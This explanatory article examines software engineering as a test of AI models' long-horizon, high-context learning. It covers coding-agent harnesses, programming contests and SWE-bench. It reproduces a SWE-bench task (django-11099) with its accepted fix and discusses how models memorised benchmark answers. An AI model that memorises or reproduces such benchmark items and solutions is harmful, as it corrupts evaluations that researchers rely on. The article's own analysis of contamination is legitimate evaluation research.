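# Software engineering as a test of long-horizon, high-context learning in AI models

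## What is being tested, and why software is used to test it

Software engineering is the work of writing, repairing and maintaining computer programs. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents, systems in which a large language model (a program that learned to produce text from a vast amount of existing text) reads a project's files, changes them and runs the result with little help from a person. In the last few years, researchers have given these agents programming tasks to answer more general questions about the models: whether they can keep at a task that would occupy a person for hours or weeks, whether they can take in the peculiarities of one particular project, and whether they get better with practice. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Researchers can learn a good deal about the first two from a high score on a software test without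 learning whether the model improves with practice.

### How a coding agent works

The model in an agent takes in and produces text, and it relies on other software to open files and run programs. This software is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the system layer that wraps the model and manages its execution". In some systems, called pipelines, a human designer fixes the order of the steps beforehand and the model fills in each one, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025). In an agent proper, the model chooses each step based on the result of the last.

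This example of a small repair is adapted from *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides. A program searches a list of records from the command line and crashes when someone enters an empty search. Its owner wants it to print "no results" and finish normally, while searches that contain words still work as before. The program's files are in a repository, which also stores the history of every change to them.

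*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that follow in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model can call, a note of the folder it is working in, and the owner's request. The model responds with a command, such as a search of the files for the function that handles queries. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats. The model's next command opens the file, which shows that the code takes the first word of the query without checking that there is one. The model then issues commands to add two lines that handle the empty case, add a test for an empty search, and run that test along with the project's others. Two tests fail and 14 pass, because the new lines altered a message that another part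 of the program relied on. The model corrects this, and all 16 tests pass. It then writes a short note of what it did instead of issuing another command, which ends the loop.

On a working project, the change would now go in as a pull request, a proposal that a maintainer (a person responsible for the repository) reads and then accepts, sends back or rejects. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, usually has no maintainer, so its builders rely on hidden tests, automatic checks that the model can't see while it works. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. In this example, one such test would run an empty search and look for the "no results" message. Other tests already pass and should keep passing, so a fix that breaks ordinary searches counts as a failure.

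Codex resends the full record at every step because each call to the model starts from nothing. The record has to fit in the model's context window, which is the largest number of tokens (pieces of words) the model can read and write, combined, in one call. The empty-search repair would fill little of it, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request and run out of room. When the record passes a set length, Codex therefore replaces it with a much shorter version, a process engineers call compaction, and the model continues from there. The model loses any detail left out of the shorter version unless it finds that detail again in the files. There can also be far too many files to read. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of real reported bugs, the average codebase has 438,000 lines and the average repair touches 33, so much of the job is finding where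 to make the change.

How well the harness does all this can change a result considerably. The UT Austin slides cite an experiment in which LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, changed the harness but kept the same model. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest gain came from requiring the agent to run a check on its solution before declaring it finished. Previously, the agent had reread its own code, judged it fine and stopped. A published score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and two scores for the same model may not be comparable if the harnesses differ.

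### Length, context and experience

Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled human would need to complete it, and call this its horizon. A high-context task depends on a lot of knowledge that is specific to one codebase, team or history and is not in the request. Long tasks in real companies tend to be high-context too, which is probably why people treat the two as the same.

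Two invented cases show how a long-horizon task differs from a high-context one. In the first, a weather service publishes a 60-page description of the file format its stations use, with 500 sample files and the correct reading for each, and asks a programmer to write a complete reader for the format. The work might take three weeks, but any competent programmer could do it without knowing the weather service, its staff or its older software, because the description and samples contain everything needed.

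Suppose a wholesaler's invoicing program rounds half-cents up, and a manager wants it to round them down. A second program, in another department's repository, checks each month's invoices for customers in one country against the old rounding. It does this because of a dispute four years ago that nobody wrote down. An employee who remembers the dispute would adjust both programs in five minutes, but a newcomer would change one word in the first program, see every test pass, and break the month-end accounts.

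The wholesaler's case also shows that the length of a task in human time depends on who does it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They tried out a handful of issues from a repository at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. One issue called for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes, an outside contractor took 93, and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) failed in all 30 attempts. On the four issues that both groups tried, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but the contractors' times fitted the models' success rates reasonably well and the maintainers' times did not. This suggests that a horizon in hours describes the work of a capable person who is new to the codebase.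 METR's guidance in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is to read a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, distinguishes background knowledge, such as the programming language and the program's subject matter, from knowledge of the repository and knowledge of procedure. A model learns much of the background in training, but it has to learn what is specific to the repository while it works, from code, tests, documents, old discussions and the history of changes. Some of this knowledge isn't recorded in any of these sources. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a case in which the agent's code had to obey a rule that appeared neither in the request, nor in the function's declared inputs and outputs, nor in the source code it depended on. The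 agent saw no reason to look further and confidently submitted well-formed code that failed every test.

Missing knowledge does not explain every failure in a large codebase, though. Many projects keep context files, which are notes about the repository that the harness adds to the prompt. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that these notes did not help. The study also examined attempts that had failed only one to four tests, where a single missing fact might have made the difference, and traced those failures to skill. In one of them, the agent had the right rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. The finding is less relevant to rules like the one in *PRAXIS*, because a context file can't include a rule that nobody has thought to write down.

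Improving with experience is also a separate ability. An agent might correctly repair fifty bugs in the wholesaler's program, yet search through the files for the fiftieth exactly as it did for the first. It would have shown that it can handle a high-context job, but it would have learned nothing from the earlier repairs.

### Where learning can happen

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's behaviour as a probability, which can be slightly simplified to π(y | c, θ). This is how likely the model is to produce the output y given its context c, the text it reads, and its weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model of fixed design, these are the only two inputs, so experience can affect what the model does later only by changing the text it reads or by changing its weights.

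In practice, this leaves three places where a model can learn. The first is training, before release, when developers adjust the model's weights using an enormous body of text and practice tasks. This is how a model learns Python, the common libraries and the usual reasons a program crashes on empty input.

The second is within a single task, where the model can use whatever has accumulated in its context window. During the empty-search repair, the model learned from two failing tests that another part of the program relied on a certain message, and its next edit took this into account. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, and what it learned is lost when the session ends.

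For an agent to learn across tasks, the third place, something has to outlast the session. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in agents as the use of past actions and feedback to update lasting state in the harness, the model's weights, or both. Most agents in use have only the harness route open to them. Retraining is costly and complicated, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains, so developers usually leave the weights frozen, and then everything an agent learns on the job has to reach the model as part of its input. Often the vehicle is humble, a file named AGENTS.md in which a person or an agent records commands, conventions and hazards for later sessions. (Whether the code an agent leaves behind should count as memory too is a matter of dispute.)

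Written memory can introduce errors of its own. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) considers a coding agent that fixes a boundary-value bug, writes down a rule for such fixes, and retrieves the rule when it meets similar bugs. A shared memory may also add that rule to prompts for sorting problems, where it does not apply. Notes also go out of date, and then mislead the agent in every session in which it reads them.

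Neither route is clearly better. As Mirtaheri and colleagues point out, text in the context works immediately and needs no training. But the window is finite, old and new experience must share it, and the model has to process all of the text again for each task. Changed weights take up no room in the window, but changing them takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can make the model worse at another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods of both kinds and concluded that the right one depends on how the surroundings change. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and its weights shift towards whatever earned a reward, adapted best when facts had changed since training, but noisy rewards disrupted it.

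Most benchmarks start every task with a fresh agent. The resulting score mixes learning in training with learning during the task, so it can't be used by itself to tell whether a model already knew a repair or worked it out by reading and testing. It also can't measure learning across tasks, because each task begins with an empty memory. Results from Mirtaheri and colleagues give an idea of how much learning this can miss. They arranged existing benchmark tasks into streams, each with one shared environment, such as 22 issues from a single repository. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 28.8% success across four such environments when it started each task afresh, as it would in an ordinary benchmark, and 49.4% when it had the same weights but records of its earlier attempts in its context.

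An agent's score does not show how much it has learned, even when it keeps its memory between tasks. As Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Learning Bench*, a strong system can score well throughout without learning anything, while a weaker one can improve and still finish behind. They therefore run each system on the same tasks in two ways. In the stateful run it keeps its experience from earlier tasks, and in the stateless run it starts each task afresh. The gain is the stateful reward minus the stateless reward. A system that solves 80% of tasks in both runs has a gain of zero, while one that solves 30% in the stateless run and 50% in the stateful run has a gain of 20 points, even though it still solves fewer tasks than the first.

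### Why researchers chose software

These questions could also be asked about legal work or nursing. Software has practical advantages that other fields mostly lack, but each advantage has a drawback.

The most obvious advantage of software is that a computer can check the answer. Jimenez and colleagues chose coding problems because they can be hard to solve yet easy to verify by running tests. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein contrasted this with creative fiction, where it is very hard to write code that verifies whether a story is any good. However, tests catch only what somebody thought to test. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and found that tests can become the basis for judging an agent "simply because they exist". Anything a computer can grade can also be used to train models, with the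 tests as rewards, so METR (2026) considers it hard to make gradable tasks that do not overstate the models' abilities even slightly.

Software repositories record years of real work in chronological order. Each change has a date, and usually a description and some discussion, so a researcher can restore a project to the day before a repair, give that version to an agent, and compare the result with what the project's developers did. The order also matters for studying how agents learn from experience, because later tasks in a project build on earlier ones, unlike exam questions. But public repositories are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data, so a model may have already seen the answer. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) lists this contamination among the main weaknesses of existing benchmarks.

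An agent can also work on a copy of a software project, in a sealed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. If it deletes the wrong folder, researchers can discard the copy and start another. Mirtaheri and colleagues had their model make 16 attempts at a task in parallel, which would not be possible in a hospital or law office. But the copy leaves out the colleagues, customers and neighbouring systems that make real work high-context. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in having little outside context.

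Human working time gives a common scale for very different tasks, from picking out a file to speeding up a trading simulation. Programmers do much of their work alone at a screen, so timing them is feasible, though expensive. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The scale is limited because the time a task takes depends on how well the person knows the project, as the ten files of comments showed.

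Software engineering is also tested because the work is valuable. Companies pay a great deal for software, and AI companies need it for their own research, so progress here can speed up further progress. Rein gave this as a main reason for METR's choice, since the catastrophic risks that most concern METR depend on what models can do in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's production codebase, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026) cautions that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. His own estimate, which some of his METR colleagues dispute, is that coding agents alone have more than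 doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. Benchmark tasks with hidden tests also nearly always resemble the work of junior staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff begin with requests such as repairing a broken export button, move on to open-ended investigations, and eventually decide what the team should build.

Another reason Rein mentioned is that AI developers have put more effort into software than into most other fields, so tests there measure what the developers are trying to improve. A critic can reply that these tests overstate what models can do in general, because models remain poor at things nobody has worked on. Rein called the concern legitimate. He said that if the methods that succeed on software are general, applying them to other work may be relatively easy and require commercial effort more than new discoveries. He added that how far the methods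 generalise was still an open question.

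## Programming contests: hard problems that need little context

In a programming contest, competitors get the same few problems and a fixed time, typically two to five hours, to write a short program for each. Each problem statement gives all the requirements, including the input, the required output, and the limits on input size, running time and memory. An automatic judge runs each submitted program on hidden tests. Competitors need no knowledge of any company, team or existing codebase, so a model can reach the top of these contests without ever having had to navigate someone else's project.

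### From the statement to an algorithm

In a small contest-style problem, a program receives a shop's profit or loss for each of *n* days and must print the largest total over any run of one or more consecutive days. There are at most 200,000 days, each figure is between minus one billion and one billion, and the program has one second to run.

The obvious method is to try every first day with every last day. With 200,000 days, there are about 20 billion runs of days to check. An ordinary processor performs perhaps a billion simple steps per second, so this program would be too slow on the largest tests. An experienced contestant can tell from the input limit alone that the program has time to go through the list only a few times.

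It helps to consider only the runs that end on a particular day *i*. The best of these either starts on day *i* or extends the best run that ended the day before, and extending is worthwhile only if the earlier total is above zero. If a_i is the profit on day *i* and b_i is the best total of a run ending that day, then

b_i = a_i + max(0, b_{i−1}), with b_0 = 0,

and the answer is the largest b_i. For profits of 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6 and 3, the values of b are 3, −2, 4, 3, 5, −1 and 3. The answer is 5, from the run 4, −1, 2. The program needs one pass through the list.

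The program can still be wrong. If the shop lost money every day, a program that starts its best total at zero will print zero instead of the smallest loss. A total can also reach 200 trillion, but a common type of integer can only hold values up to about two billion. Hidden tests usually cover both cases. A careful contestant therefore also writes the slow program and compares the two on thousands of short random lists, where the slow one is easy to trust.

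This is a textbook exercise. Problems in the top contests may need several such ideas in a row, none of them obvious, but the finished code is often still short. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that Przemysław Dębiak, a leading competitor known as Psyho, described the problems in one world final as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement.

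### Contest problems and repository work compared

| | Contest problem | Task in a repository |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the request | The statement contains every rule and limit | A short report or request; the rest is in the code, its history or people's memories |
| Starting material | An empty file and a few sample inputs with answers | An existing codebase, often a very large one |
| Size of the change | One new program, usually a single file | Anything from one line to many files, and it has to fit the code around it |
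| Feedback while working | The competitor's own test runs, plus the judge's verdict on each submission | Test runs and error messages; on the job, also comments from reviewers |
| Grading | Hidden tests, within set time and memory | Hidden tests in a benchmark; on the job, a maintainer's judgement |
| What earlier work carries over | General techniques | Techniques, knowledge of the project, and the earlier code itself, which later changes must build on |

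Contest problems differ from typical software repairs mostly in how little a programmer has to find out before writing any code. The amount of code matters less, since a contest program can easily be longer than a typical repair. Like most benchmarks, contests are also poorly suited to testing whether a model learns across tasks, because the model normally starts each problem afresh.

Contests differ in how much a competitor can learn while working on one problem. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for school students, the organisers divide each problem into subtasks with different input limits and award points for each. The slow shop program might earn the points for lists of up to 2,000 days. Contestants can submit up to 50 times per problem and see their subtask scores. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the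 university championship, a program must pass every test to count. If a team eventually solves a problem, each earlier wrong submission adds 20 minutes to its time.

### From a million guesses to first place

Two early contest systems, DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) and its successor AlphaCode 2, generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, then used a hand-designed procedure to pick ten to submit, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces, a website that runs regular contests and rates competitors by their results against one another.

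OpenAI's models improved through reinforcement learning that taught them to reason at length before answering. The company tested them by simulating Codeforces contests held after their training data ended, with the full hidden tests and the usual time limits. GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, was rated 808 (11th percentile). The reasoning model o1 reached 1673 (89th percentile), and an early version of its successor, o3, reached 2724 (99.8th percentile).

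The same paper describes a less impressive performance at the 2024 IOI. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra contest training. Like the students, it had ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. The system generated 10,000 programs per subtask, grouped those that gave identical outputs on test inputs it had written itself, and submitted programs from the most promising groups. It scored 213 out of 600, at the 49th percentile. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold, so the system had written much better programs than the ones it selected. On the same problems, o3 later scored 396 within the limit of 50, without an elaborate selection procedure. During training it had learned to write a slow, reliable program and check the fast one's answers against it, as contestants do.

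In 2025, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants at the IOI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* reports. At that year's ICPC finals, where teams of three share one computer for five hours, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*, the system had the same time limit, problem sheets and judge as the students, and no harness built for the contest. GPT-5 supplied answers to 11 problems that were correct on the first submission, and an experimental model supplied the answer that solved the hardest on the system's ninth. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the system could run code but had no internet access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely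 and solved ten problems, which Google DeepMind (2025) calculated would have placed it second. These are still the latest finals, because ICPC now lists the 2026 event for April 2027.

AI systems' margins over the best human competitors grew in 2026. The Japanese contest organiser AtCoder invites about a dozen of the world's best competitors to its annual final. In the algorithm division of the 2026 final, where each problem has an exact solution, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The system had no internet access and used what one of its developers called a small harness. It needed about three hours to solve the fourth problem. The developer said on a livestream of the event, cited by The Decoder, that the team could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

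At the 2026 IOI, a system from the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600, while the top student, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fine-tuned one of NVIDIA's models on worked solutions to past problems and ran it during the contest, before the problems were public. In each of five rounds, the system generated at least 200 programs per problem and submitted ten of them. It then put the subtask scores and some of the submitted programs into the prompt for the next round. The team kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet use, but nobody from the IOI supervised the run, and the result is unofficial. The system also used up to 760 high-end processors, far more computing power than the contestants had.

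These rounds are a form of in-context learning. In tests on the 2025 IOI problems, the average score rose from 344 after one round to 502 after five. Some of that rise would have come from extra attempts alone, because each subtask keeps its best score. On the ICPC problems, where the judge only accepts or rejects a program, the average rose from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 after two rounds and then levelled off. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a plain rejection gives the model less information to use.

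Commercially available models can also solve very hard contest problems. For NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), journalists tested models on a problem from a Codeforces contest held five days earlier. Only one of 519 contestants had solved it, finishing 110 minutes into the contest after working on other problems. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in under 13 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in under 16, with no internet access and only this problem to solve. Both programs passed the journalists' own checks, but the journalists did not submit them to the official judge. Claude Opus 5.5 responded with a command to write a slow program and test its idea, but got no further because the journalists had switched off its tools for that run. This was an informal test on one problem, but the Claude result shows how much a score can depend on the harness.

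### Long contests that still need little context

All these problems are short and self-contained, so we can't use success on them to separate the effect of length from the effect of context. AtCoder's heuristic contests come closer to separating the two because they can last for days, yet everything a contestant needs is still in the statement or can be found by experiment.

The problems in these contests have no known perfect answer. In one problem, a contestant's program receives a large set of pickup and delivery points on a grid, chooses a required number of them, and plans a route that visits each pickup before its delivery. Shorter routes score better. Contestants get about four hours or, in the long format, one to two weeks. They spend the time repeatedly changing their program, running it on sample maps, and studying the routes it produces.

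*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 of these contests into a benchmark. A model can run its program on test inputs any number of times within the time limit, then submits one version for scoring on hidden inputs. The benchmark ranks the score against those of the original human contestants and converts the rank into a performance figure, usually between 0 and 3,500. The human average is 1,260. Of the mid-2025 models that wrote a program with almost no revision, o3 did best, averaging 1,044. A smaller model, o4-mini, averaged 841 in that setting, but 1,520 when it could spend four hours revising its program using the results of its earlier attempts. That would put it in the top quarter of human contestants.

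It did worse on the long contests, averaging 1,307 against 1,677 on the short ones. Imajuku and colleagues attribute this to the way the models work. A model can try more than a hundred programs in four hours, which no person could do, but it struggled to match the more sophisticated solutions that people develop over weeks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they had four hours on every problem, even those that people had been given a week or two to solve.

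Live contests have since superseded those results. In AtCoder's ten-hour heuristic final in 2025, Dębiak beat a model from OpenAI by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions*. The model had led for most of the day. That December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which had developed ALE-Bench with AtCoder, won a regular four-hour contest against 804 people at a cost of about $1,300. It called two commercial models nearly 4,800 times and summarised what had worked so that later attempts could use it. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, looked through the agent's logs and did not find the experimental insight he had expected a winner to need. He attributed the win to an overwhelming number of trials combined with the models' reasoning. The win was well above the agent's usual level, as its results across all its contests gave it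 a rating equivalent to 66th place.

The organisers of the two-day 2026 heuristic final chose a problem meant to favour humans. OpenAI's system still won easily, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

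So a task's length alone no longer keeps people ahead of models, at least for tasks of up to a couple of days where a program can score every attempt immediately. If the same models do worse on a two-day job in a company's codebase, the cause is more likely missing context or slower, vaguer feedback than the job's length.

### Does contest skill predict engineering skill?

OpenAI's 2025 paper offers a partial test, because it reports scores for the same models on contests and on engineering tasks. GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and o3 ranked in the same order on Codeforces and on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 real software issues. From each model to the next, the Codeforces rating rose by 450, 415 and 1,051 points, and the SWE-bench Verified score by 8.1, 8.6 and 22.8 percentage points, or roughly one percentage point for every 50 rating points.

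The paper's other engineering test, HackerRank Astra, consists of 65 multi-file projects and fits this pattern less well. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose by about ten percentage points from GPT-4o to o1-preview. It rose by only three from o1-preview to o1, although the gain on Codeforces was nearly as large as in the previous step.

OpenAI concluded that better reasoning helps with real engineering as well as with contests. That is plausible, but four successive models from one company can't establish that contest skill itself predicts engineering skill, because each model had more training than the one before, and scores on almost any two tests would tend to rise together. The models also used different harnesses. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to edit files or run code, so on SWE-bench Verified it worked inside Agentless, a third-party open-source harness.

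A better experiment would train a model only on contest problems and then test whether its engineering scores changed. Ficek and colleagues did the first half. They gave a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano, extra training on contest problems and tested it on *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a set of olympiad-level problems. The share it solved with a single program rose from 17.6% to 71.6%, compared with 66.4% for gpt-oss-120b, a considerably larger model from OpenAI. But the team evaluated its models only on contests and warns that the findings may not generalise beyond them. Until someone also measures the effect on engineering scores, there is little reason to expect that a model trained this way has improved as much at engineering.

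Results from ALE-Bench also hint that contests and software engineering may reward different behaviour. On a ten-problem subset, o4-mini averaged 1,411 in a simple loop that kept asking it for a better program, but only 859 in OpenHands, a general-purpose harness for coding agents. Judging by the costs, the OpenHands agent often stopped early. Stopping once the program works is sensible when fixing a bug, but in a heuristic contest a working program can usually be improved for a higher score.

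When a company releases a series of general models, their contest ratings are probably a fair guide to which will be the better software engineer. Ratings are a much worse guide when one of the models was trained specially for contests, or when the engineering job depends on knowledge that no contest problem statement contains.

### The case for contests

Contests still have strengths that are hard to reproduce in engineering benchmarks. Organisers write new problems for each event and keep them secret until it begins, so a live contest avoids the contamination that affects benchmarks built from public repositories.

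Grading is also more exact. In the shop problem, every possible input has one correct output, so the judge can't reject a correct program because the problem setter had a different behaviour in mind, though the tests can miss a faulty one. A bug report, by contrast, may allow several reasonable repairs, and hidden tests written for one can reject another.

Programming contests also provide a human baseline. Raxmatullayeva (2026), in *From code to reasoning*, counts 386 contestants from 97 countries at the 2026 IOI, and each AtCoder heuristic contest attracts around a thousand. Contestants work on the same problems under a time limit, and they are trying to win. A comparable baseline for repository work requires recruiting and paying programmers one at a time.

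AI models are nearing the highest possible score in contests with exact solutions, where a system can do no better than solve every problem. Heuristic contests avoid this limit because a better route or schedule may always exist, so scores can keep rising after models pass the best humans.

Contest results also help researchers interpret failures on other programming tasks. When a model that can win an AtCoder final gets a two-line repair wrong in an unfamiliar repository, weak algorithmic skill is probably not the cause. Researchers can look instead at what the model did not know about the project, whether it found the right files, and how it connected the new lines to the old code.

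## Fixing real reported bugs: SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench tests models on repairing large programs that other people wrote, which programming contests leave out. Jimenez and colleagues built it in 2023 from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their repositories. Users post bug reports and requests there, called issues. GitHub keeps each issue along with the change that resolved it, so the researchers could collect real requests that already had an accepted answer.

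SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. It keeps only those that maintainers accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. Those tests were run on the code with and without the fix, and every case in which no test went from failing to passing was dropped, leaving 2,294 tasks. For each task, a model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It gets credit only if its change makes all the failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that already passed, which typically number 51.

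### A two-line repair in Django

One of the tasks, django-11099, comes from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The issue's title is "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". Django checks each new username against a pattern of permitted characters, and a user noticed that a name ending in a line break passed the check.

An agent could start by searching the repository for "UsernameValidator", which leads to the file `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. The file contains two validators, one for unaccented letters and one for letters of any alphabet, and both use the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The square brackets hold the permitted characters. The dollar sign is meant to mark the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break, whereas `\Z` matches only at the end. The developers fixed the bug by changing two lines, replacing the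 dollar sign with `\Z` in both validators. A suitable hidden test checks that both validators reject a name that ends in a line break, while older tests confirm that Django still accepts ordinary names.

This issue's title almost indicates where the bug is. Other issues describe only a symptom, and the agent has to work out which part of the program causes it. The average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files, and the average fix edits 1.7 of them, changing roughly one line in every 13,000 in the codebase.

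### From 2% to 96%

In the first experiments, in 2023, the models could not explore the repository. A keyword search chose files that shared words with the issue, the researchers pasted as many as would fit into the prompt, and the model wrote its change in a single response. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Poor searching was only part of the problem. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of files, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. But Claude 2 still solved only 4.8% when the researchers supplied the right files, and 5.9% when they cut those files to the lines that needed changing plus 15 lines on either side.

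Letting the model search and edit for itself helped. SWE-agent, a 2024 harness with commands designed for models, reached 12.5%, according to *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025).

Some of the tasks were impossible as written. Their tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, checked something the issue left out, or failed because of how the computer was set up. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one independently. It published the 500 that seemed free of these faults as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

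Verified soon became the score AI companies quoted when they released a model. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examined the 99 entries on its public leaderboard and the 79 on the leaderboard for a smaller subset. Most entries came from companies, which did not have to disclose how they obtained their results. The best Verified score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. By November, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 96.2% and Claude Opus 5 96.0%, according to *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026).

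These scores aren't all directly comparable, because the early ones are for all 2,294 tasks and the harnesses have changed a great deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, uses only 484 of the 500 Verified tasks and upgraded its harness in February 2026 (*SWE-bench Verified*). Some current results are also hard to reconcile. Alibaba's largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 85.6% in the November comparison, while the lighter Qwen3.8-Flash averaged 97.0% in *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The improvement since 2023 is far too large to be explained by differences in set-up, but gaps of a few points between current models mean little.

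### Why a high score stopped being informative

The Django repair also appears in the evidence that models had seen the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and published an investigation of contamination. It had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 rounds per task, trying to draw out remembered details. For some tasks, all three reproduced the accepted fix or specific wording from the issue. Given only the label django-11099 and a request to quote the task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected lines and their position in the file. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints, then reviewed the published cases by hand.

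A model can also use this knowledge without quoting it. In another Django task, the hidden tests required a new option named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the option had perhaps been added around Django 4.1. The model had learned this in training. Such knowledge helps with real work on Django, but it would not help with a company's private code.

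OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had raised the scores. A 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, cited in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), compared how often models reproduced SWE-bench fixes and comparable code from outside the benchmark. They reproduced the SWE-bench fixes far more often, so general familiarity with public code does not fully explain the results.

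The hidden tests still had faults despite the 2024 review. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one issue asked for a diagram tool to show the types of a program's variables, but the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution with any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description left out. One pull request had fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but the task described only one of them, and models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

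A score of 96% looks odd given these figures. About 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified, are faulty, and OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or person. A model with no prior knowledge of the tasks might therefore be expected to score around 84%. A model that scores 96.2% fails only 19 tasks, so it must have passed at least 63 of the faulty ones. Memorization may not explain all of these passes, since newer models may be better than o3 at guessing an unstated name from a project's conventions. Still, the last ten or so percentage points are poor evidence of skill at repairing software.

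OpenAI sells models that compete on these leaderboards, and Anthropic's models had held the top score on Verified for most of the benchmark's history, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). OpenAI's decision therefore calls for some caution. But its evidence included its own models, and it published the transcripts next to the original fixes so that readers could compare them. The tests are also too lenient, since maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass.

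New tasks allow a more direct check for contamination. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of 1,319 issues posted between January 2024 and April 2025 in 93 repositories. The Microsoft team used an AI agent to set up each project so that they could keep adding recent issues. In a controlled comparison, the same agent and model consistently did worse on SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench. The researchers suggest that models had become too closely fitted to the older benchmark.

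Contamination would produce this result, but two other differences might too. The newer issues come from many more projects, most of them less familiar to the models. The team also selected tasks automatically, so more faulty ones may have got through than in Verified. The models tested were early ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jimenez and colleagues had earlier compared results on issues from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models, though none of those models solved even 5% of either group.

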